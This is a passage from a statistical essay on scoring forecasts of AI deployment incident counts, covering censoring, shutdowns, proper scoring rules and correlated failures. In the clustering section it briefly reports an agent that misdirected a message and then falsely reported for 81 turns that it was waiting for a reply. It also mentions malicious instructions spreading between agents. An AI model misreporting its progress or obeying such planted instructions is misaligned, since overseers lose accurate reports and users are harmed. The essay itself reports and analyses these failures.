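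Bouaziz compared nine models by ten-fold cross-validation. This means splitting the patients into ten groups and predicting each group with models fitted to the other nine. A random survival forest supplied the censoring weights. The gains over a model without covariates include these:

| Model and covariates | Gain at 1,000 days | Gain at 1,500 days (80% interval) | Gain at 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
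| Cox: age | 0.008 | 0.050 (−0.790 to 0.603) | 0.200 |
| Cox: age, type | 0.622 | 1.237 (0.741 to 1.875) | 1.790 |
| Ghosh–Lin: age, type, diabetes | 0.810 | 1.423 (0.177 to 2.332) | 2.121 |
| Cox: age, type, diabetes | 0.847 | 1.490 (0.168 to 2.390) | 2.194 |
| Multi-state Cox, stratified by type: age, diabetes | 0.853 | 1.526 (0.269 to 2.426) | 2.160 |
| Aalen: age, type, diabetes | 0.818 | 1.541 (0.556 to 2.540) | 2.227 |

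The Ghosh–Lin model predicts the expected count directly, the multi-state model lets the rate change after each admission, and the Aalen model adds the effects of covariates instead of multiplying them. Adding the type of atrial fibrillation to age as a predictor raises the gain at 1,500 days from 0.050 to 1.237, as one would expect from the numbers of admissions in the two groups.

The order of the leading models is much less certain. At 1,500 days the Aalen model is ahead of the stratified multi-state model by 0.015, but the interval for each is about 2 wide. At 1,000 days the multi-state model leads, and the Aalen model is behind the ordinary Cox model. Bouaziz recommends the Aalen and stratified multi-state models, but the data do not justify preferring them to the other models with the same three covariates.

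Also, the intervals show the spread across ten test groups of about 17 patients each and are not confidence intervals for the average gain. As in the comparison of the two Claude Opus models, an interval for the difference would be more useful. Bouaziz does not give one and leaves confidence intervals to later work.

The choice of model matters for individual patients. For a 60-year-old with diabetes and persistent atrial fibrillation, the stratified multi-state model predicts 1.03 admissions within 1,500 days and the Cox model with the same three covariates predicts 0.76, although the two models' gains at that time differ by only 0.036.

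### When the launch date reveals the end of observation

The weights rely on the assumption that units with the same covariates could have been observed for different lengths of time. This assumption fails when the covariates determine when observation ends. Suppose a forecaster predicts the number of incidents in the first two years after launch, and the analyst stops collecting data on 31 December. A deployment launched on 1 July then has six months of follow-up. Statisticians call this administrative censoring, because a calendar date causes it. If the launch date is among the covariates, G is 1 for the first six months and 0 afterwards. Weighting can't make up for the later incidents, because they have no chance of being observed.

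Kvamme and Borgan (2019) show in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* how a G of this kind affects the weighted Brier score. Each observed event has weight 1, and units censored before t without an event drop out. Among recently launched units, only those with events remain, so a forecast of probability 1 scores best for them. Bouaziz's score has the opposite bias. With the same G, its weighted count becomes the raw number of recorded incidents, so the best forecast for the deployment launched in July is its expected count over six months rather than two years.

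A simulation by Kvamme and Borgan shows how a forecaster could score better than the true probabilities when data are censored. Every individual had the same distribution of event times, and a covariate revealed when observation would end. A neural network trained without the censored cases learned to predict that everyone would have the event by that time. The true probabilities scored better than the network on complete data, but the network scored better on censored data under the weighted Brier score, both with Kaplan–Meier weights and with the true G.

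They found a similar pattern in data on customers of the music service KKBox. Follow-up ended on 29 January 2017, so its length depended on when each customer first subscribed. With Kaplan–Meier weights, a classifier that discarded censored customers appeared better at long horizons than a method that handled censoring properly. With weights from a flexible model, the proper method mostly appeared better, but the result depended on the cap placed on the weights. The true probabilities are unknown, so no one can prove from the data alone which method was better.

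Kvamme and Borgan did not see the problem in another simulation, where the end of observation was hard to infer from the covariates, and they think it is unlikely to affect classical statistical models. But for an AI deployment, the length of follow-up is known from the launch date and the closing date. Leaving the launch date out of the weights is safe only if it is unrelated to the incident rate, which is doubtful when newer deployments run newer models.

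Their remedy, the administrative Brier score, uses no weights. To score forecasts for time t, it averages the squared errors over only the units whose planned observation lasts at least until t. The same rule works for counts. The scorer must know the planned end of observation for every unit, including those that have already had an event. But at long horizons only the oldest deployments remain, and a forecaster who does well on those may do worse on recent launches.

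### Scoring over the known window

A simpler method keeps all the deployments. Each forecaster gives an expected count for every length of follow-up, and the scorer compares the number of recorded incidents with the forecast for the period observed. For example, a deployment observed for six months is scored on its six-month forecast. The squared-error identity applies directly, with the length of follow-up added to the information set, as long as that length gives no information about the incidents. A closing date fixed in advance meets this condition.

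*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a general justification for a way of scoring forecasts of event times. The method censors the forecast in the same way as the data, then applies an ordinary proper score. If the scorer does not know when observation would have ended, the method averages over the possible end times, using the same censoring distribution for every forecaster. In the paper's experiments, this ranked the true forecast first under several kinds of censoring, while methods that derived their weights from the forecast being evaluated sometimes reversed the ranking.

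Scoring over the window can also be more efficient. In the example with a rate of 1, suppose one forecaster gives the correct rate and another gives 1.5. Separating them with the same precision as complete follow-up takes about 1.7 times as many deployments with the window score, 2.35 times as many with Bouaziz's weights, and 3 times as many with the administrative score. But the window score cannot test any part of a forecast beyond the observed windows. Long windows also have more influence on the result, because both the counts and the differences between forecasts are larger.

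Some deployments have a planned closing date but may drop out before it. *Estimation of the censoring distribution in clinical trials* treats these two kinds of censoring separately, because the closing date is known for every participant, while a drop-out time is observed only if it comes before both the event and the end of the study. In its simulations, this sometimes made the estimated censoring distribution less variable. For incident forecasts, the scorer can use the closing date to define the window and use weights only to account for operators who stop reporting early.

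### Shutdown as a terminal event

An operator may permanently shut down an AI system because it has failed repeatedly. Shutdown is a terminal event, like death in the hospital data. No more incidents occur, so the scorer knows the deployment's final count. The record also ends when reporting stops, but incidents may then continue unrecorded.

With a terminal event, the true expected count is

μ*(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) λ(u) du,

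where S(u) is the probability that the system is still running at time u and λ(u) is the incident rate among systems still running. Treating shutdown as censoring removes S(u) from the formula, because the weights bring back incidents that shutdown prevented. In the first version of the paper, Bouaziz simulated models that made this mistake. They predicted too many events and scored very poorly.

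The error is worse when shutdown follows failures. Suppose half of the deployments have 1 incident per quarter while running and half have 3, the records do not show which is which, and after each incident the operator shuts the system down with probability 1/2. The expected count for the quarter is 1.17 with these shutdowns and would be 2 without them. A scorer who treats shutdown as independent censoring gets a weighted count that averages 1.76, which estimates neither quantity. The deployments with the higher incident rate tend to shut down sooner, so most of those still running have the lower rate, and giving them more weight cannot recover the incidents that the higher-rate deployments would have had.

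In Bouaziz's score, G therefore refers only to the end of observation. If a system shuts down in the second week, its count stays the same until the end of the quarter, and the shutdown adds no weight to its earlier incidents. Scores over a known window must also use a window that runs to the planned closing date. If the window ended at shutdown, its length would reveal part of the outcome, because a short window would usually mean the system had just failed.

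Forecasters then have to predict shutdowns as well as incidents. In Bouaziz's simulations with a terminal event and 800 training units, a model with the right covariates in both its recurrent-event and terminal-event parts had an average gain of 10.78 at t = 2.9. Omitting one covariate from the terminal-event part reduced this to 7.07, although both models had a gain of 1.68 at t = 1. A low predicted count can mean either that a system is safe or that its operator will soon withdraw it, so a forecast is more useful if it gives the probability of shutdown separately.

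An operator may keep its system running but stop reporting after a bad month. Incidents continue, so this should not be modeled as a shutdown, but the censoring is not independent either. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2026) addresses this problem for single events with a Brier score that uses a copula, a function that links two distributions, to model the dependence between event time and censoring time. Across 12 datasets with artificially created dependent censoring, this method reduced the error in estimating the score by 12 to 16 percent on average compared with the usual weights, so most of the error remained. Because the censoring was artificial, the results could be checked against the true event times. A register of AI incidents allows no such check for operators that have stopped reporting.

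## Scores for the whole predicted distribution and the choice among scores

Squared error divides into model error and irreducible noise, and every other proper scoring rule divides in a similar way. As before, let S(P, Q) be the average penalty when the forecast is the distribution P and outcomes follow Q. Then

S(P, Q) = d(P, Q) + H(Q), where H(Q) = S(Q, Q) and d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q).

d(P, Q) is the divergence between forecast and truth, and it is never negative because the score is proper. H(Q) is the entropy, the average penalty for reporting the true distribution. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) describes it as the average ability of a distribution to forecast outcomes drawn from itself. If Q is the distribution of a deployment's count given the information set, the expected score is the average over deployments of the sum of the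 two terms, and only the divergence depends on the forecast.

*Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) shows that the two terms for squared error are model error and noise. The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the forecast probability of the count that occurred. Its entropy is Shannon entropy, the measure of uncertainty used in information theory, and its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (Waghmare and Ziegel).

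Squared error and the logarithmic score can rank deployments differently by noise. The two deployments described earlier both have an expected count of 1, but the first has Poisson counts and the second has ten incidents in one quarter out of ten and none in the rest. The noise under squared error is 1 for the first and 9 for the second. Under the logarithmic score it is 1.30 for the first and 0.33 for the second, because the second has only two possible counts, one of them very likely, and the logarithmic score does not depend on how far apart the counts are.

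Even for one score, the level of the noise is partly a convention. Adding any function of the outcome to a score changes its entropy but leaves the differences between forecasters' scores unchanged. For example, dropping y² from (x − y)² gives x² − 2xy, which ranks forecasters the same way but has negative entropy.

A score can also be constructed from an entropy function H. For a yes-or-no event, H is a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. If a forecaster reports p and the true probability is q, the expected penalty is the height at q of the line that touches the curve at p. When the curve is concave (bending downwards), this line never falls below it, so no report has a lower expected penalty than q. The curve p(1 − p) produces the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under a mild regularity condition, all proper scoring rules arise in this way, including those for whole distributions.

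### The family of scores for an expected count

A scorer who wants only the expected count has many consistent scoring functions to choose from. Gneiting restates a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1971: under weak conditions, a scoring function is consistent for the mean if and only if it has the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function (one that bends upwards) and φ′ is its slope. The penalty is the vertical gap at y between the curve φ and the line touching it at x. Taking φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Taking φ(x) = x(log x − 1) and dropping the term that contains only y gives the Poisson score,

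S(x, y) = x − y log x.

The Poisson score is named after the Poisson distribution, whose logarithmic score is x − y log x + log y!, where the last term does not depend on the forecast x. But the counts need not follow that distribution. If the true expected count is μ, the expected Poisson score is x − μ log x, whatever the distribution of the counts. Its slope, 1 − μ/x, is zero at x = μ. The best forecast under the Poisson score for the deployment with ten incidents in one quarter out of ten is therefore 1. Brehmer and colleagues, who apply the score to Italian earthquakes, call its connection with the Poisson distribution "purely formal".

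The Poisson score gives a forecast of exactly zero an infinite penalty if any incident follows, whereas squared error gives a penalty of 1 for a single incident.

Members of the family can still rank imperfect forecasters differently. Forecasters B and C tied under squared error, with a model error of 1 each. Under the Poisson score, the expected penalty above the minimum is μ log(μ/x) − μ + x, which averages 0.01 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.22 for C, so C ranks above B. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements remain even with unlimited data, and that no choice of proper score avoids them.

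These scores also work with incomplete follow-up. The formula is linear in y apart from φ(y), which the scorer can drop. Bouaziz's weighted count W has the right mean, so the scorer can use x − W log x and get the same expected ranking as with complete data.

### Why large deployments dominate squared error

Deployments differ greatly in exposure, the amount of use over which incidents could occur. If the forecast and the count are both 100 times larger, squared error is 10,000 times larger, while the Poisson score, written so that a perfect forecast scores zero, is 100 times larger. Gneiting describes a family of scores, introduced by the econometrician Andrew Patton, in which multiplying both numbers by c multiplies the score by c to the power b. Squared error has b = 2 and the Poisson score has b = 1. With b = 0, the size of the deployment would not affect the score, and *Statistical Inference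 for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes that econometricians regularly use this version for variance forecasts. But it requires positive outcomes, and many incident counts are zero.

Suppose 99 deployments each have an expected count of 2 and one very large deployment has an expected count of 200. One forecaster is right about the small deployments but 10 percent too high on the large one. Another is right about the large deployment but predicts 4 instead of 2 for each small one. Summed over all deployments, the first forecaster's model error is 400 and the second's is 396, so the second does slightly better under squared error. The corresponding totals under the Poisson score are 0.9 and 60.8, so the first does much better.

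Squared error also makes the result depend heavily on luck in the large deployment. In a single quarter with independent Poisson counts, the total difference in squared error between these forecasters has an expected value of 4 and a standard deviation of about 570. Under the Poisson score, the expected difference is 60 and the standard deviation is about 10.

A scorer can reduce the influence of large deployments by dividing each penalty by a number fixed in advance, such as planned exposure. Weighting by the observed count is a mistake, because it changes the best forecast. Gneiting shows that if the penalty is y(x − y)², where x is the forecast and y is the observed count, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is E[Y²]/E[Y] instead of the mean. For a Poisson count this ratio is the mean plus one, so Forecaster C, who predicts one incident too many everywhere, gives the best forecasts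 under this penalty, with 2 for quiet deployments and 4 for busy ones.

### Weighting by decision thresholds

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) gives a practical interpretation of the choice among these scores. Suppose that before the quarter begins, an operator can buy a safeguard that prevents every incident and costs as much as the harm from θ incidents. The operator buys it if the forecast x is above θ. If the operator buys it and the count y would have been below θ without it, the operator has overspent by θ − y. If the operator does not buy it and y is above θ, the operator has lost y − θ. The elementary score S_θ(x, y) is this regret, which equals |y − θ| when the forecast and the count fall on opposite sides of θ, and zero otherwise.

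Ehm and colleagues prove that every consistent scoring function for the mean is a weighted combination of elementary scores,

S(x, y) = ∫ S_θ(x, y) w(θ) dθ.

When φ is smooth, the weight w(θ) is its second derivative, φ″(θ). Squared error has a weight of 2 at every threshold. The Poisson score has weight 1/θ, so it puts more weight on low thresholds, which correspond to decisions about cheap safeguards that are worth buying even when few incidents are expected.

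For the three forecasters, the average regret per deployment, beyond that of an operator who knows the true expected count, is as follows at four thresholds:

| Cost of safeguard, θ | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

B and C lead to the same mistakes on quiet deployments. On busy ones, B's forecast of 2 leads to a mistake when the safeguard costs between 2 and 3, and C's forecast of 4 leads to one when the safeguard costs between 3 and 4. Squared error weights these two ranges equally, so B and C tie. The Poisson score gives more weight to the lower range, so B scores worse than C.

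A is at least as good as B at every threshold, and therefore under every consistent scoring function. But A does worse than C at some thresholds. When the safeguard costs 2.9, for example, A's forecast of 2.8 for busy deployments wrongly leads the operator not to buy it. A score that put most of its weight on thresholds near 2.9 would rank C ahead of A.

With real data, a scorer can plot each forecaster's average elementary score against θ, a graph that Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram. If one curve is lower everywhere, the ranking on those data does not depend on which consistent score the scorer uses. If the curves cross, as they do for the Italian earthquake models, the scorer has to decide which thresholds matter. For incident forecasts, the scorer should decide before the outcomes are known, based on the safeguards that operators might buy. Giving some thresholds no weight makes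 some forecasts indistinguishable. If only thresholds between 0.5 and 5 count, for example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.4 always receive the same penalty.

### Equal means, different tails

Any score for the expected count, such as squared error, gives two forecasts with the same mean the same penalty. Suppose one forecaster predicts a Poisson distribution with mean 2. Another predicts a negative binomial distribution with mean 2 and variance 6, so the probability of n incidents is (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ. The negative binomial is a standard model for counts that vary more than Poisson counts. *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules* (Moore, Rosato and Maskell, 2021) uses it for daily COVID-19 deaths and hospital admissions.

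The Poisson forecast gives ten or more incidents in a quarter a probability of about 0.00005 (one quarter in 20,000), while the negative binomial forecast gives 0.017 (one in 58).

Three scores that can separate the two forecasts are in common use for counts. The logarithmic score has already appeared. The ranked probability score is

RPS(P, y) = Σₖ (Pₖ − 1{y ≤ k})²,

where Pₖ is the forecast probability of k or fewer incidents and 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if that happened and 0 if not. It adds up the Brier scores for the questions "at most 0?", "at most 1?" and so on. The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean m and variance s²:

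DSS(P, y) = (y − m)²/s² + log s².

If the negative binomial forecast is correct, the expected scores are:

| Score | Poisson forecast | Negative binomial forecast | Share of the difference due to counts of ten or more | Independent deployments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 6 | 6 | none | no number is enough |
| Logarithmic | 2.27 | 1.91 | 38% | 58 |
| Ranked probability | 1.28 | 1.20 | 8% | 50 |
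| Dawid–Sebastiani | 3.69 | 2.79 | 66% | 161 |

The last column gives the number of deployments at which the expected difference is twice its standard error. The negative binomial column gives the entropy, which is the noise under each score.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast that treated the observed outcome as nearly impossible. If ten incidents occur, the penalty is 10.2 for the Poisson forecast and 5.2 for the negative binomial one. This heavy penalty is useful if the main concern is underestimating bad quarters, but it means a few extreme counts can determine which system scores better.

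The penalty is infinite if the forecast gave the observed count a probability of zero. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, observe that this can easily happen when a forecaster estimates probabilities from simulations. For example, 1,000 counts simulated from the negative binomial distribution have about a 90 percent chance of not including 20. If 20 incidents then occur, a forecaster who used the raw simulated frequencies would probably receive an infinite penalty, even with the right model. Smoothing the frequencies avoids this, but the score then depends partly on the smoothing method.

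### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score is finite whenever the forecast has a finite mean, is easy to estimate from simulations, and is measured in incidents. It also rewards forecasts that are close to the observed count, so when the count is 10, a forecast concentrated on 9 scores better than one concentrated on 2. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability assigned to exactly 10.

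It gives little information about rare, large counts. In the example, the negative binomial forecast gains 0.43 over the Poisson forecast when there are no incidents, but only 0.36 when there are ten. Most of the negative binomial forecast's advantage comes from better predicting quarters with few incidents.

A scorer can put more weight on the questions about high counts. Heinrich-Mertsching and colleagues show that combining non-negative proper scores with non-negative weights gives another proper score. But the extra weight does not fully solve the problem, because the Brier score barely distinguishes small probabilities. For the question of whether there will be ten or more incidents, the divergence between the two forecasts is 0.0003 under the Brier score, with noise of 0.017, and 0.086 under the logarithmic score, with noise of 0.088.

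The ranked probability score has another drawback when some forecasters give only a single number. If the scorer treats that number as certain, the score becomes absolute error, which rewards reporting the median instead of the expected count.

### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

The Dawid–Sebastiani score is useful when a forecaster can give a mean and a variance but not a probability for every count. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) derives it from the logarithmic score of a normal distribution. It is also proper for other distributions, but strictly proper only for the mean and variance, so any forecast with the correct two values gets the best expected score. For the deployment that has ten incidents in one quarter out of ten, a negative binomial forecast with the same mean of 1 and variance of 9 would tie with the true distribution, even though it would put the probability of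 a quarter without incidents at 0.76 instead of the correct 0.90.

The variance must be scored together with the mean because, as Brehmer and colleagues note, no scoring function is strictly consistent for the variance alone. Lindgren shows how much difference a variance term can make, using a simulation in which the spread of the outcomes varied. A fitted model that assumed a constant spread was tested on 2,000 new observations. Its average squared error was 7.39, not far above the true model's 6.68. Its Dawid–Sebastiani score, which includes the variance term, was 4.82, against 1.08 for the true model.

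Rare and clustered counts are difficult for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The score comes from a symmetric distribution, and R-universe's *Prediction scores*, a software guide, notes that skewness tends to affect it. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts a Poisson distribution with mean 0.01, and one incident occurs. The logarithmic penalty is 4.6, but the Dawid–Sebastiani penalty is 93. In the comparison above, two-thirds of the expected difference came from the 1.7 percent of quarters with ten or more incidents, which is why the score needed about three times as many deployments as the others.

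Removing the log s² term would make the score improper, because a forecaster could then reduce the penalty by claiming a very large variance. Moore and colleagues still recommend the remaining part, (y − m)²/s², as a diagnostic. Its average is 1 when the mean and variance are correct, and higher when the forecaster is overconfident. If the negative binomial forecast is right, the average for the Poisson forecast is 3.

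### Using more than one score

Held and Meyer recommend evaluating several scores, and their forecasts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland show how much the choice can matter. They compared five methods on forecasts made 30 weeks ahead for four seasons. A time-series model called glarma had the lowest root-mean-squared error, 5,558 cases, but the worst Dawid–Sebastiani score, which they attribute to its excessively wide predictions. A simple forecast from the same weeks in earlier years had the best Dawid–Sebastiani and logarithmic scores. Four seasons are too few to establish which method is better, but squared error alone would not have revealed the problem with glarma's uncertainty.

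Reporting several scores also lets an organiser choose the most flattering one afterwards, so the organiser of a comparison of incident forecasts should name the main score in advance. For expected counts across deployments of very different sizes, the Poisson score is usually a better choice than squared error. For full distributions, the logarithmic score is the most informative of the three about severe quarters, provided every forecaster gives a positive probability to every possible count. The ranked probability score helps check whether a few extreme counts produced the result.

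## What happens when deployments fail together

The sample sizes given so far, such as the 58 deployments needed to distinguish two forecasts by the logarithmic score, apply only if deployments are independent. Bouaziz's results also depend on this assumption. When deployments share a model or an update, the average score in any one quarter can be far from its expected value, no matter how many deployments it includes.

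An incident can make further incidents in the same deployment more likely, or a common cause can change the incident rate of many deployments at once. These two kinds of dependence affect scoring very differently.

### Failures that lead to further failures

Statisticians call a process self-exciting if each event temporarily raises the chance of another. *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (Brisley, Ross and colleagues, 2023) fits such a model to violent incidents in a psychiatric hospital, which tend to come in bursts. In the model, the expected number of incidents in the next interval is a background rate plus a contribution from each past incident. If an incident on one ward raises the chance of an incident on another, the paper calls this cross-excitation.

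The clearest evidence that an AI model's errors make its later errors more likely comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Language models had to keep a running total, looking up a word's value in a supplied dictionary at each turn and adding it. The researchers then changed the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The larger this share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened even to models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at that turn when the record was correct. Because the researchers inserted the errors, a harder task cannot explain the decline. However, Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

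Records of agent runs show much stronger clustering, but its cause is less certain. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs. In software engineering and computer use, where every step was labeled, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Part of this ratio may reflect difficulty, because wrong steps cluster in hard tasks even if no mistake causes another. *ReCAPA* (2026) describes a way to separate the two explanations. The method pairs a run at its first error with an error-free run at a similar point in a similar task, then compares their error rates a few steps later. Pairing can control only for differences in difficulty that the matched features capture.

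The amount of clustering also depends on what the scorer counts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the origin of 95 failed runs. The median fault entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. In one of the paper's examples, an agent renamed its own account to match the colleague it was supposed to contact, sent its question to the wrong person, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A scorer could count this as one incident or as dozens of wrong steps.

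Clustering within a deployment is partly useful for forecasting. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found that models using an agent's incident history predicted held-out incidents better than matched models without it. A forecaster can therefore use incidents from before the quarter, but incidents that trigger others during the quarter increase the variance of the count.

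Suppose each incident triggers an average of one third of another incident in the same quarter, while the expected counts stay at 1 for quiet deployments and 3 for busy ones. The variance of each count is then 2.25 times its mean, so the noise rises from 2 to 4.5, and a scorer needs 2.25 times as many deployments to compare A and B with the same precision. But adding deployments still averages out luck, as long as they are independent of one another.

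### Causes that many deployments share

One software release spread the school-bus fault to Waymo's whole fleet, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The release of 20 August 2025, which most vehicles received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the fault. Waymo identified it in October, after noticing that these events had become more frequent, and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November.

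A forecaster working on 1 October could have known about the release but not the fault, so the forecast would have been too low across the fleet. The forecaster would also have found it hard to predict when the problem would end. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

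Deployments can also fail together without a faulty update. A later filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Five such events occurred in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, and seven vehicles entered active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Every recalled vehicle had the weakness, but the incidents clustered where the vehicles encountered roadworks.

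Several shared causes can overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and the third told the agent to be brief. The changes started and ended on different dates and affected different parts of the traffic. At first, the company found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so knowing which model a deployment used would not have been enough to identify the shared causes.

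Insurers worry about the same problem because a fault in one supplier's model could produce claims from many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes these single points of failure from external triggers, such as a court ruling that expands liability for many companies, and from interactions between agents. The last group includes malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, which would be a form of cross-excitation. The paper also notes that providers maintain several model families with different weaknesses, which limits the damage from any one fault.

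Using different models gives only partial protection, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

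Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, also found that more capable models behaved more alike, this time in simulated trading. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but with only seven models and 21 pairs, their test could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found.

A third estimate, from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), is an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models from different companies on 568 yes-or-no questions. This figure is hard to interpret because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so it includes the luck of the question as well as the forecaster's mistake. Three forecasters who all knew the true probabilities would have perfectly correlated errors. Luck cannot explain the whole result, though, because Spiro's figures imply an average covariance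 of about 0.125 between the models' errors, and luck can contribute at most 0.084, the Brier score of the human crowd on the same questions. The rest is error that the models share, possibly because the crowd had information they lacked.

Scores become unstable when something that the information set does not reveal changes the incident rates of many deployments. A shared weakness alone does not make incident counts dependent in the sense that matters for scoring. For example, if every deployment has a known fault that causes one incident a quarter, each true expected count already includes that incident.

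### What survives in the score difference

Let a and b be the forecasts of A and B for a deployment, and define A's lead as B's average score minus A's. Replacing N by μ* + (N − μ*) in the two penalties gives

(b − N)² − (a − N)² = (b − μ*)² − (a − μ*)² + 2(a − b)(N − μ*).

Averaging over n deployments gives

A's lead = difference in model error + (2/n) Σ (a − b)(N − μ*).

The N² terms cancel, as before, but the sum still includes luck. Luck has mean zero whether or not the deployments are independent, for the same reason that the cross term in the squared-error identity does. The expected lead is therefore always the difference in model error.

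Dependence affects the variance of the sum. Given the information, that variance is

(4/n²) [ Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² Var(Nᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ) Cov(Nᵢ, Nⱼ) ].

The n variance terms are divided by n², so their total contribution shrinks towards zero as deployments are added. The n(n − 1) covariance terms are almost as numerous as the n² in the denominator, so their contribution can level off at a positive value if the counts tend to rise and fall together.

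Ross and colleagues write the same result in a simpler form for trading agents. If each term has variance σ² and the average correlation between terms is ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ².

Adding more agents removes the first part but leaves ρσ². In their experiment, this floor was about half the variance for a single model.

### A shared shock in the running example

Suppose each quarter a random factor G multiplies the incident rate of every deployment. G has a gamma distribution, a common model for positive quantities, with mean 1 and variance 0.5. In a quarter with G = 2, quiet deployments average 2 incidents and busy ones average 6. For a given G, the counts are independent and follow Poisson distributions. The forecasters do not know G when they make their predictions.

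The true expected counts are still 1 and 3, because G averages 1. The variance of a count with mean μ is now μ + 0.5μ², which is 1.5 for quiet deployments and 7.5 for busy ones, so the noise rises from 2 to 4.5. The expected scores of A, B and C become 4.54, 5.5 and 5.5, and A's expected lead over B is still 0.96.

With an unlimited number of deployments, the luck specific to each one averages out, but G does not. A's lead in a quarter is then

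0.96 + 1.6(G − 1).

The standard deviation of this lead is 1.6 × √0.5, or about 1.13, which is larger than the expected lead. A loses whenever G is below 0.4, which happens in about 19 percent of quarters. In those quarters, busy deployments average fewer than 1.2 incidents, so B's forecast of 2 is closer than A's 2.8, and B gains more on them than A gains on the quiet deployments.

The earlier case of self-exciting incidents also had noise of 4.5, so it provides a direct comparison. The table shows the standard deviation of A's lead in one quarter, for deployments drawn at random from the two groups:

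| Deployments | Independent, Poisson counts | Independent, self-exciting | Shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.07 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.13 |

When deployments share a shock, going from 100 to 1,000 of them barely improves precision. Even an unlimited number gives only the precision of nine independent deployments with the same noise.

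A scorer who overlooks the shock and treats the deployments as independent will be much too confident. With 1,000 deployments, the usual standard error for A's lead is about 0.10, but the true standard deviation is 1.14. In about 12 percent of quarters, this scorer would find B significantly better than A at the 5 percent level. The scorer would also declare a winner between B and C in about 95 percent of quarters, even though their expected scores are equal. The winner would usually be C when the shock had raised incident rates and B when it had lowered them.

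B and C are harder to compare than A and B because their overall levels differ. With many deployments, the effect of the shock on the lead is 2(G − 1) times the average of (a − b)μ*. This average is 0.8 for A and B, but its absolute value is 3 for B and C, so the difference between B's and C's scores has a standard deviation of 4.24 per quarter.

More quarters solve the problem if their shocks are independent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting A's lead with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the normal approximation requires

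(1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.28 / 0.96² ≈ 11 quarters,

where 1.28 is the variance of the quarterly lead. A t-test, which allows for having to estimate that variance, needs about 13. The comparison would therefore take around three years, however large the fleet.

### Forecasters who can see the shock

A forecaster who knew G in advance would predict G incidents for each quiet deployment and 3G for each busy one. Only the Poisson variation would remain uncertain, so the expected score would be 2, compared with 4.54 for A. As with the regulator's queue of unregistered incidents, a forecaster with more information can predict variation that is noise to A.

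Real forecasters may have some of this information. An operator may know that an update is due next week, or may see failures rising before outsiders do. In the Waymo case, the company's engineers had found the fault by the end of October, but the public filing is dated 10 December. To compare reasoning rather than access to information, the organiser has to set a common deadline and give every forecaster the same records, including the known update schedule.

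### Counting periods and causes instead of deployments

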